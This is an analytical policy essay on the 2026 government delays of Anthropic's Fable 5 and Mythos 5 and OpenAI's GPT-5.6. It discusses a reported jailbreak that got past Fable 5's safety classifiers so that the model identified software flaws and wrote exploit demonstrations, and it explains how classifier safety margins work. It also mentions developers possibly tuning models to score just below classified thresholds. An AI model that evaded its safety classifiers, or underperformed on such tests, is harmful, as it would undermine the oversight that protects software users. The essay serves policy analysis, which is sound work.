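Neither of Anthropic's official accounts, published on 12 and 30 June, mentions or denies such a request. If officials did ask first, the omission is important, because by refusing, Anthropic gave up at least some chance of avoiding the order. How a refusal would look depends on what they asked for. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic could quickly fix one particular bypass but could not promise that nobody would ever find another like it. Refusing to fix the bypass would look stubborn, while refusing to make that promise would look honest. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had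 blocked the reported technique, which suggests that any request was only for the fix.

### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about what makes a bypass dangerous. Sacks argued that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people would get abilities they should not have. On that view, Anthropic had a duty to fix any weakness, "big or small". Anthropic argued that the danger depended on what an attacker gained, and that the bypass gave them nothing new if other public models could already do the same work.

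In its 30 June account, Anthropic explained how a real bypass of its safeguards could be harmless. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably innocent. It calls this a "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore get help only with requests in this margin, which carry little risk. According to Anthropic, that is all Amazon researchers had done when they got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws.

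The company supported this with tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In its later account, Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate how someone could exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Anthropic said that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If so, the omission hardly affects the technical argument. It still affected what readers would have understood on 12 June, when the company mentioned only minor flaws.

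Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal at stake in the dispute. Mowshowitz found its version more plausible than the government's, since it would be odd to lie about something that would soon come out. He also pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had demonstrated a substantial bypass, which Anthropic disclosed in the documentation for Fable 5, and had said it was making progress towards a universal one. Anthropic said in its statement that no tester had yet found a universal bypass and that somebody probably would one day, but it did not mention the institute's reported progress.

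A week after the shutdown, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* still left open whether Amazon's finding was severe, and whether the administration had acted out of concern for security, dislike of Anthropic, or both.

### Private messages at Anthropic, public posts from OpenAI

Anthropic's employees knew little more. On 17 June the New York Times published extracts from their internal messages, several of which NDTV repeated. One employee asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Another wrote, "I don't understand what the issue is," and a third asked what colleagues were telling their clients. On Tuesday, four days after the order, someone asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?"

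The Times reported that management's explanation had changed several times. Some employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security vulnerability. Staff also worried about Anthropic's plan to go public, for which it had filed confidential paperwork earlier that month.

The messages are valuable because their writers were not addressing the public, but a newspaper chose them for an article about confusion. They contain almost no argument, and nobody quoted defends Fable 5's safeguards or discusses whether a government should be able to withdraw a model. The employee who asked whether "they" wanted the company to exist was attributing a motive to the government, which the official statement had carefully avoided doing. One question doesn't show that the suspicion was common, but it does show that "misunderstanding"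 did not satisfy everyone at Anthropic as an explanation.

Some of the bluntest public remarks by AI company staff came from OpenAI. Ryan Brewer, a member of its technical staff, wrote that if the government went on like this, the most advanced AI would be available only in "a small set of buildings in the Bay Area", and added, "Shame." *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected his post. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon made a similar joke, drawing on Vernor Vinge's science fiction, in which superhuman thought is possible only in some regions of the galaxy. "You will only be able to think superhuman thoughts in America," roon wrote, before narrowing the region to a few buildings in San Francisco.

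The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models. Yo Shavit, also of OpenAI, warned that OpenAI researchers on visas should plan for the same restriction. He thought they would probably lose access to internal models within a couple of months and be unable to do their jobs. "I hope the company acts to prevent that," he wrote. thezvi reproduced his post and roon's.

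All three objected to a restriction on a competitor. OpenAI stood to gain customers while Fable 5 was offline, so commercial interest alone would not explain their complaints. They were also worried for themselves and their colleagues, since the government could do to OpenAI anything it did to Anthropic, and two weeks later it partly did. Their posts fit the obstacle frame, but they describe a burden that falls more on foreigners and on colleagues with visas than on customers in general. None of the three discussed whether the bypass was dangerous.

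The same round-up includes reactions from ten people, none of whom worked for Anthropic. This may be because lawyers usually advise staff to say little in public when their company is about to list its shares, and because Amodei was in talks with the administration that week. An employee's angry post could have harmed both the listing and the talks.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because its users were a known group of organisations. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

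Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. The settlement would therefore mean more refusals for users, over a technique that Anthropic still considered harmless. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported CAISI's view fairly, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the order. But the wording is Anthropic's, and CAISI may have been less enthusiastic.

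The tone had changed since 12 June. Anthropic now wrote of "a constructive resolution" and dropped both the word "misunderstanding" and the charge that the government had acted unfairly. It promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to work beside government testers and a share of its computing power for government research. It also proposed a common scale for judging bypasses, which would measure:

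- how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first of these. Anthropic had continued the disagreement more diplomatically by proposing its position as an industry standard.

The earlier complaint remained in one passage near the end, where Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all leading developers. Bove described the company's new relationship with the administration as an uneasy truce and pointed out that open hostility could hinder the share sale.

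Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the work with Anthropic had served "to ensure alignment across the US Government", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He seems to have meant agreement among agencies, in which case part of the delay was spent getting officials to agree with each other.

Anthropic also gave Claude a notice on how to describe the episode. The notice, which Willison (2026) reproduced in August, lists the four dates and states that Anthropic suspended access to comply with the controls. It tells Claude to confirm this "matter-of-factly" and otherwise to treat the controls like any other political topic, without sharing opinions. The notice omits Anthropic's own opinion, which the company had expressed forcefully in June.

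### OpenAI tells its staff, then the public

On Wednesday 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees at a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. According to one of The Information's two sources, he described this as the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. Altman also spoke to Lutnick about the model that day, according to Axios.

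In a memo the next day, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during ..." and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". He said OpenAI would work with officials and other companies on "a more sustainable approach for future releases".

OpenAI's announcement, published on Friday, described a smaller role for the government than the memo had. According to the memo, officials were approving customers, but in the post OpenAI wrote that it was starting with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Someone who read only the post could have thought that OpenAI had chosen the partners itself and was keeping the government informed. Journalists did not adopt the softer wording. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026) described the early users as people "selected by the U.S. government".

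The post was, however, blunter than the memo about the policy itself. In the memo, Altman had told employees that the arrangement was not what OpenAI preferred in the long term. The post listed who was losing out: users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders and global partners. The inclusion of cyber defenders is important because it makes security an argument against the delay too. Holding back a model that can find software flaws also keeps it from the people who would repair them.

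The difference in audience probably explains some of this. Employees needed to know who was approving customers because they would be dealing with them. The public post had to satisfy people who could not get the model, without telling officials that they were running a licensing system that the president's order of 2 June had ruled out.

OpenAI also planned to use the preview for its own testing. It warned early users that the safeguards might block or slow legitimate work, and wrote that finding this out was "part of what the preview is designed to test". It had already used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated attempts to break the safeguards, and said that outside experts would keep trying to break them during the preview. A customer could reasonably conclude that some limited release made sense anyway, but OpenAI did not say whether it would have held one without being asked.

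OpenAI did not say in the post what the government was afraid of. The closest thing to a public explanation was the remark by Axios' anonymous source about "Mythos-like" capability. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI used the same comparison as a selling point, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, while writing only about a third as much text. OpenAI also said Sol fell short of the level its safety policy treats as critical. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

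The Fable 5 affair hints at what the administration might have done if OpenAI had refused. If Sacks and Politico were right, Amodei had turned down a request earlier in the same month, and an order followed. So Altman's claim that the preview was the quickest way to a general release looks quite realistic. But the preview was not necessarily a response to Anthropic's troubles, since Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown.

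CAISI then ran its additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release that Thursday. The White House official who denied that OpenAI had needed permission also said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. Both could be literally true if officials approved the names of early customers but gave no formal permission for the launch, though this distinction would have made little difference to customers who were not on the list.

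GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, roughly when Altman had hoped, and by then he was describing a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Early testers talked mostly about the product. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quoted a post by Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath AI, in which he called it the best model he had ever used. Theo Browne of T3 Chat mentioned losing access, but as praise for the model: "I quickly started to go insane without it."

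### Harsher words from outside the companies

People who worked for neither company used much stronger language than Anthropic's official "we disagree" or Brewer's "Shame". Dean Ball, then at a think tank, called the order against Anthropic "cartoonish". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought targeted controls on access to models were prudent but called the Commerce Department's strategy "incoherent and self-defeating", according to *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos*. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who usually opposes AI regulation, found the action "truly outrageous". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among customers across the technology and security industries.

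Ball made his "cartoonish" remark as an outsider, but according to Transformer, OpenAI hired him as its head of strategic futures within about a week of the order. His later comments count as staff statements only if he had joined OpenAI by the time he made them.

In mid-June, Sacks blamed Anthropic for the order and presented the administration as patient. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that by the end of the month, after the request to OpenAI, he was warning that America would depart from its "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril". He may have seen Fable 5 as a special case, with a specific fault that its maker would not fix, and become alarmed when restrictions began to look routine.

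Three posts by OpenAI employees and a handful of messages from Anthropic employees are far too few to show what the staff of either company thought. Kahn reported that, on the night of the shutdown, Ball speculated that people who fear AI could threaten humanity's survival, perhaps including some at Anthropic, might welcome the order because it could slow the technology down. None of the quoted employees welcomed it, although anyone at Anthropic who was pleased would have had little reason to tell anxious colleagues that week.

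## The view that an imposed delay is an obstacle

In June, company staff mostly complained about delays by naming the users who had lost access. Security experts, investors and start-up founders explained at more length why they thought the delays did harm. They argued that the government was taking useful tools from people who protect computer systems, favouring large organisations over small ones, and wasting a lead over Chinese developers.

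### What defenders lost

On 14 June, two days after the order on Fable 5, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, and a group of colleagues published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had just over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories also included a principal engineer at Google, which competes with Anthropic, and a security researcher at Nvidia.

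Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who maintain software need AI to find and fix its flaws before attackers exploit them.
2. The technique that alarmed the government only got Fable 5 to review code, which is defensive work.
3. Attackers can already do the same with other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7.
4. The order therefore takes more from defenders than from attackers.

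Stamos defended the second premise in an interview with Axios. He thought officials were worried that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", which shows that a flaw is real. He accepted that an attacker can use one as a blueprint, but said security teams also use them to work out what to protect. Only the Mythos models could build a complete attack by themselves, and only vetted organisations had access to those.

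AI Village, a group that has run public events for breaking AI safeguards, helped draft the letter. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) adds that attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws more and more quickly, and that many independent developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up. Many of those developers are not US citizens, so an order against foreigners can hurt people who maintain software that Americans use.

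The third premise weakens the first, however, because if other models could find the same flaws, defenders could have used those models while Fable 5 was offline. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other", according to SC Media. He also noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, since Project Glasswing had only about 200 members by then. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, criticized some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

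The signatories could reply that Fable 5 was no better than its rivals at the task Amazon tested but better at the longer task of repairing software. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* offers some support for this. It reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on projects typical of paid remote work. Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent of them to a professional standard, about double the score of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. So the shutdown sent many customers back to a much weaker model for 19 days. But the index does not focus on security, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few security teams had probably come to depend on it.

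The security researcher Bruce Schneier thought Fable 5 differed from earlier models less in its analytical ability than in needing less of a "harness", the software that guides a model through a task. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) collected his remarks. If he is right, the model would be especially useful to small security teams that cannot build a good harness, but also to unskilled attackers. Schneier doubted the order would help, because he thought the danger came from the general growth of AI abilities rather than from one model.

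OpenAI returned to the needs of defenders in August, after its own imposed delay had ended. Its *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI-enabled attacks would spread within months and described a limited "defenders' window" for fixing old weaknesses. A short window makes each week of delay more harmful to defenders, but it also makes a release that helps attackers more harmful, since so many systems remain unrepaired.

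### Large customers and small ones

During the GPT-5.6 preview, around 20 organisations could use a model that their competitors could not buy. Early access lets an organisation start building products sooner. If officials are also more likely to approve organisations they already know, which tend to be large, then approving customers one by one gives large firms an advantage over small ones.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, has made a broader version of this argument about AI regulation. He set two exaggerated narratives against each other in a long satirical post, according to another outlet's summary relayed by Coinlive. In one, regulation stifles garage start-ups, adds to the compliance burden and weakens Silicon Valley. Satire is a poor guide to what its author would defend literally, and Andreessen's firm makes its money from start-ups. But the worry about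 compliance is reasonable, because a large company can afford staff to deal with Washington and a firm of five people usually can't.

There is little evidence about who gained from the preview. OpenAI described the first customers only as a "small group of trusted partners", so outsiders cannot tell how many were large. The early testers Pietro Schirano and Theo Browne both run start-ups. But Browne lost access at some point, so an early tester was not necessarily on the list that officials reviewed.

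The return of Anthropic's models is better evidence of unequal treatment. The government first cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and even their foreign employees could use it, according to reports that mjtsai collected. Fable 5 stayed offline for several more days. But Anthropic had always restricted its Mythos models to selected organisations, so the government was partly following the company's own division of customers. A delay that a company chooses itself can disadvantage small firms just as much if only approved users get access in the meantime.

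Small firms may also suffer more when a model becomes completely unavailable. Tech Brew reported that an AI legal start-up had sued the government, claiming that the loss of Fable did "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. This is a plaintiff's claim, and a surprisingly strong one given that Fable had been on sale for only three days. The National Security Agency also lost access while testing Mythos, so size and official status did not always protect users.

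Not all founders saw the government as an obstacle. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that its involvement was "actually super important", as long as it balanced safety against broad access. Other founders mainly wanted clear rules.

### How much of the lead did the delays use up?

David Sacks appealed to competition with China when he warned at the end of June against abandoning a pro-innovation strategy. The argument works only if American developers are ahead, their lead is worth keeping, and a US delay slows them but not their Chinese rivals. If all three are true, every delay gives up some of that lead.

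According to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks questioned in September why AI companies should need the government's permission to slow down. He may therefore object more to officials setting the pace than to a slower pace.

How much a delay matters in this race depends on the size of the lead, which researchers measure in different ways. In April CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. This compares types of model rather than countries, but many of the leading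 open-weight models were Chinese. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted a figure of roughly nine months in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* on thezvi.

| Estimate of the lag | Months | Fable 5's 19 days as a share of it | GPT-5.6's 13 days as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, June 2026 | 9 | 7% | 5% |
| CAISI, April 2026 (DeepSeek only) | 8 | 8% | 5% |
| Epoch AI, average from 2023 to late 2025 | 7 | 9% | 6% |
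| Epoch AI, open against closed models in 2026 | 4 | 16% | 11% |

By these estimates, each delay was short compared with the lead. Holding back every new model for two months, as a government might, would use up much more of the lead, between about a fifth and a half.

The percentages probably overstate the damage, because they are calculated as if delaying a release also delayed research. Andrew Curran, in a post Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that the policy on GPT-5.6 slowed only how fast laboratories could release models, not how fast they could train them. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI would keep working on the next model on the same schedule, so the losses would not accumulate. If releases took two months longer, a public lead of nine months would shrink to seven and stay there.

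This reply is weaker for the order against Anthropic, which also barred the company's foreign employees from using the models. Delays could also slow research by reducing funding. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the government's new role was "hugely bearish" for investors. A company with a lower valuation will find it harder to pay for computing power. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, thought AI had advanced quickly partly because laboratories kept surpassing one another's models. A queue for approval could weaken that competition.

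On 16 July, a week after GPT-5.6's full release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which made the American lead look much smaller. K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Developers tend to publish flattering benchmarks, but even these put K3 close to the American models and not clearly ahead.

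The timing of Kimi K3's announcement is the strongest numerical evidence for the obstacle view. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the model would have been on the market for 20 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The delay reduced that to seven days, so OpenAI lost 13 days in which it could have sold GPT-5.6 to front-end coding customers without this competitor.

The delays can hardly have created that competitor, though, since Moonshot must have done most of the work on so large a model before June. The American lead was also already shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10 to 15 percent on leading benchmarks over the previous year, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Most of that fall came before the government withdrew any model. Use of Chinese models surged in June,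 but Axios linked this to customers trying to cut costs.

Releasing a model widely can also help Chinese developers. Anthropic has accused several of them of "distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic said that Alibaba had tried to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report that suspicions about a China-linked group's access to Mythos had partly motivated the June order. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in talks about the Fable jailbreak. If the report was right, officials thought restricting the models would protect the American lead.

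### What an argument from cost leaves out

Mowshowitz thought the government's way of approving customers was terrible, but he didn't think a short wait did much damage. He called the first few weeks "mostly 'free'", because companies have other work to finish before a launch and often seem to rush it. He thought delays of several months would be dangerous for American competitiveness.

GPT-5.6's 13-day delay falls within that free period. Fable 5's 19-day delay is harder to excuse on these grounds because Anthropic had already launched the model and customers had begun to use it. Withdrawing a product interrupts work in progress, which postponing a launch doesn't do.

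The losses from delaying a model have to be compared with the harm that the delay is likely to prevent, so even large losses would not show on their own that the delay was a mistake. Similarly, if engineers close a bridge, drivers can work out exactly how many hours they lose, but to judge the closure they also need to know how likely the bridge was to fail, how many people would have been hurt, and whether the repairs will help.

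The June letter's signatories wrote that the order had caused its damage "without any real risk to justify it", and supported that claim by naming other models with the same abilities. Their case therefore depends on a technical comparison that testers can check. Sacks's warning about the race with China included no comparable estimate of the danger, so it would apply equally to a harmless model and a very dangerous one.

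### Recognising the obstacle frame

A statement that presents a delay as an obstacle mentions its drawbacks and the officials responsible, but not the danger they feared or the test that would settle the matter. Kedrosky's joke to Axios that the AI party now had "a hall monitor who is also diluting the punch" fits this pattern almost exactly, because the official in it spoils the fun for no stated reason.

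Trade analysts at Constellation Research picked out a sentence in OpenAI's June announcement about the best tools not reaching people who need them. That sentence clearly fits the view that an imposed delay is an obstacle. A journalist who quotes it without the post's risk-management argument makes the company sound more hostile to caution than it was.

The security experts' letter has fewer of these marks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* that the experts named the technique that had worried officials, disputed how dangerous it was, and asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process". Their main claim was still that the government stood in the way of people doing useful work.

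Speakers who leave out the danger are not always being evasive, because a company can't explain a fear that officials have not disclosed. The Commerce Department, for example, gave Anthropic no specific reason for its order. The omission matters more when the speaker knows the reason.

### Meta's delays in Europe in 2024

Meta used much the same language two years earlier in a dispute that was mainly about privacy. It had planned to train its AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the European Union, asked it to wait, and Meta paused the plan. The company said it was disappointed and called the request "a step backwards for European innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI for Europeans.

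The regulators wanted to know whether Meta could lawfully train a model on people's posts without first asking for their consent. People could object to this without believing that the model would be dangerous. Meta said it was confident that it was complying with European law, but it put more emphasis on what Europe stood to lose.

The following month, Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, in the European Union. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". No regulator had banned the model. Meta chose to withhold it but presented the delay as imposed by regulators. When the model came out in September 2024, its licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

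Meta released a text-only version of its AI assistant in EU countries in March 2025. In May, about eleven months after the pause, it began training on Europeans' public posts. The Irish regulator said Meta had by then made changes, including clearer notices to users and an easier form for objecting. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. Europeans did have to wait, as Meta had warned, but they also got a better way to keep their posts out of the training data, a benefit Meta had not mentioned when it called the request to pause a step backwards.

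## The view that government may delay a model, but only under published rules

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the government order delaying its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not meet that description.

People who object to a delay on procedural grounds would, at least in theory, accept the same delay if officials had followed published rules and explained their decision, while people who see the delay as an obstacle want it to end. Companies often make both complaints at once, as Anthropic did in June, so it takes effort to tell how strongly they mean each one.

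### Anthropic's test, applied to its own case

The government cited national security authorities as the legal basis for its order, which Anthropic itself called a "legal directive". But export control law governs who may receive a technology, and Congress did not design it to decide whether a product is safe. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order's terms show that export controls suited the problem poorly. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, harmless foreign users would have lost access to Fable 5, while American criminals could have kept using both the model and the bypass.

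The government did badly on transparency because its letter gave no specific reason. Officials might reasonably refuse to describe a bypass in public, because that would teach people to use it, but they should still give the details to the company that has to fix it. The government's best answer is David Sacks's claim that officials had already raised the problem with Dario Amodei. Yet in early August five Democratic senators were still asking for the basis of the controls and the criteria for judging models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

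Fairness could mean that Anthropic got a hearing or that the government treated it like its competitors. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a hearing of sorts before the order arrived. Equal treatment is harder to establish. Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, and that model stayed on sale. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. In a post that thezvi reproduces, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish called this "decent evidence" that officials had not simply been targeting Anthropic. However, OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

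The order specified whom it barred but was much less clear about what would end it. Anthropic had to negotiate for more than two weeks to learn that officials would accept a fix for the one technique they knew about.

Nobody disputes that the bypass existed, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it mattered. Only Anthropic published a comparison with other models. The government may have had a good technical case, but it gave outsiders no way to check it.

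If Anthropic's test is taken literally, no order that month could have met it, because Congress had not passed a law for blocking AI models. The test also makes no allowance for emergencies, and a government that learns of a serious fault can't always wait for Congress. Aviation regulators handle emergencies by grounding a type of aircraft first and hearing objections later, but they publish the order and the reason for it. The government could have published its order and reasons in June, at least in outline, without any new law.

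### Critics of improvised control

Dean Ball had made the procedural objection before either June delay. When the White House asked Anthropic in April not to expand access to Mythos, he called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer. Roytburg and Nolan quote his later complaint that the system had no "firm boundaries on state power". Ball mainly fears what officials might do with a power that has no set limits.

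Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's article, agreed with Ball's description but was more comfortable with government control. He thought it was "not necessarily a bad thing" for the government to start controlling how companies deploy AI, because companies should not decide alone what happens to abilities that matter to national security. But he called the improvised intervention on Mythos "an extremely sub-optimal solution", because the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. He blamed legislators for ignoring years of proposals. He also warned the president's supporters that they would be less happy with this much government discretion if a Democrat won in 2028.

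Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime." That describes the order against Anthropic well, but it fits the GPT-5.6 request less well because the government invoked no legal authority for that request.

Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, compared the new arrangement to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies. He said the country had gone from no AI regulation to a CFIUS for access to AI models in about a week. The comparison is slightly generous to the new arrangement, since CFIUS works under a statute with deadlines.

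Zvi Mowshowitz called the case-by-case approval of GPT-5.6's customers "rather maximally terrible", but three weeks earlier he had said people should be happy about the president's June order compared with the alternatives. A critic who posts as SE Gyges asked why anyone should now take him seriously as an opponent of regulation. Mowshowitz replied that he opposed this form of frontier AI regulation, not all of it. When the order came out, he had also warned that it gave the executive branch "essentially unlimited leverage", adding "good luck dealing with the consequences if you tell the President no."

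Others made a sharper version of the same criticism. Matjaž Leonardis paraphrased it as asking people like Mowshowitz why they opposed government control of AI once it arrived, after spending months making it seem legitimate. This is a serious problem for the procedural view, because people who argue for a power don't get to choose the officials who will use it. Mowshowitz granted that this kind of point is "always" a good one. He answered that the White House would have stepped in anyway once models could attack software this well, and that years without preparation had made the intervention clumsy. He compared himself to people who warned of a pandemic in January 2020 and then got the blame for badly run lockdowns. The comparison is fair if officials were reacting to the models themselves, but if they were partly reacting to years of warnings, the people who gave those warnings bear some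 responsibility for the result.

### The executive order of 2 June

When the two June delays began, the president had already signed an order meant to provide a regular procedure, but agencies had until 1 August to write the details. The relevant part of that order, Executive Order 14409, is section 3, which has three main elements (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

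- Agencies must create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.
- Agencies must design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.
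- Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The public would get the model after those partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have it to themselves. A company could therefore follow the framework and still release its model months after the government first saw it.

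The 30-day limit was a concession. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued this would slow product releases. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry wanted only 14 days. Neither account names the companies.

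The clause on licensing is also weaker than it sounds. It means only that section 3 doesn't create a licensing system, though officials and reporters have treated it as a ban. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers untouched, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days later. It also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt it had been through what amounted to compulsory licensing could not sue under the clause.

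The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance. Developers may well choose to take part after seeing a rival lose its best models overnight.

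### A delay that nobody decided

The White House relied on the licensing clause in July, when reporters heard that OpenAI had a "green light" to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. A White House official rejected the phrase, pointed Axios to the June order, and said that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary. By that account, OpenAI alone had decided when to release its model and to whom. But OpenAI had told its customers that it was limiting the launch at the government's request.

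Together, these two accounts leave nobody answerable for the delay. A software company that wanted GPT-5.6 in late June but was not on the list could have complained to OpenAI, which would have pointed to the government's request, or to the White House, which would have said the decision was OpenAI's. By contrast, a legal start-up that lost Fable 5 after the order against Anthropic could at least sue the government. The order was much harsher than the request, but a named department issued it and had to lift it before the barred foreign customers could return.

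The same problem would arise if officials let a dangerous model through. Suppose criminals had used GPT-5.6 to shut down a hospital's computers in August. OpenAI could have pointed out that government experts had tested the model before its release, and the White House could have replied that it had never approved the model. A drug regulator can't deny approving a harmful medicine, because its approval is on record.

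高 reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the White House was running a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once officials decide that its model is a national security risk. If she is right, an official could still defend informal requests as quick and flexible, but could less easily argue that OpenAI was free to refuse.

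### The framework so far

A White House official told CBS News that the administration had finished its framework on time, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August, officials went through it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement, but that the public would not see it.

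People briefed on the meetings described parts of it to Axios. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It exempts open models. During the 30 days, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could slow research as well as sales. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge, so a company that disagreed with the result might not know where to take its objection.

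The government has a good reason to keep its cyberattack tests and the score that triggers a review secret. If developers knew that score, some might train their models to score just below it. But only the tests and the threshold are classified. The Next Web reported that the framework itself is not, and that the White House chose not to publish it. Publishing how long a review lasts or which official approves it would not help anyone cheat on the tests.

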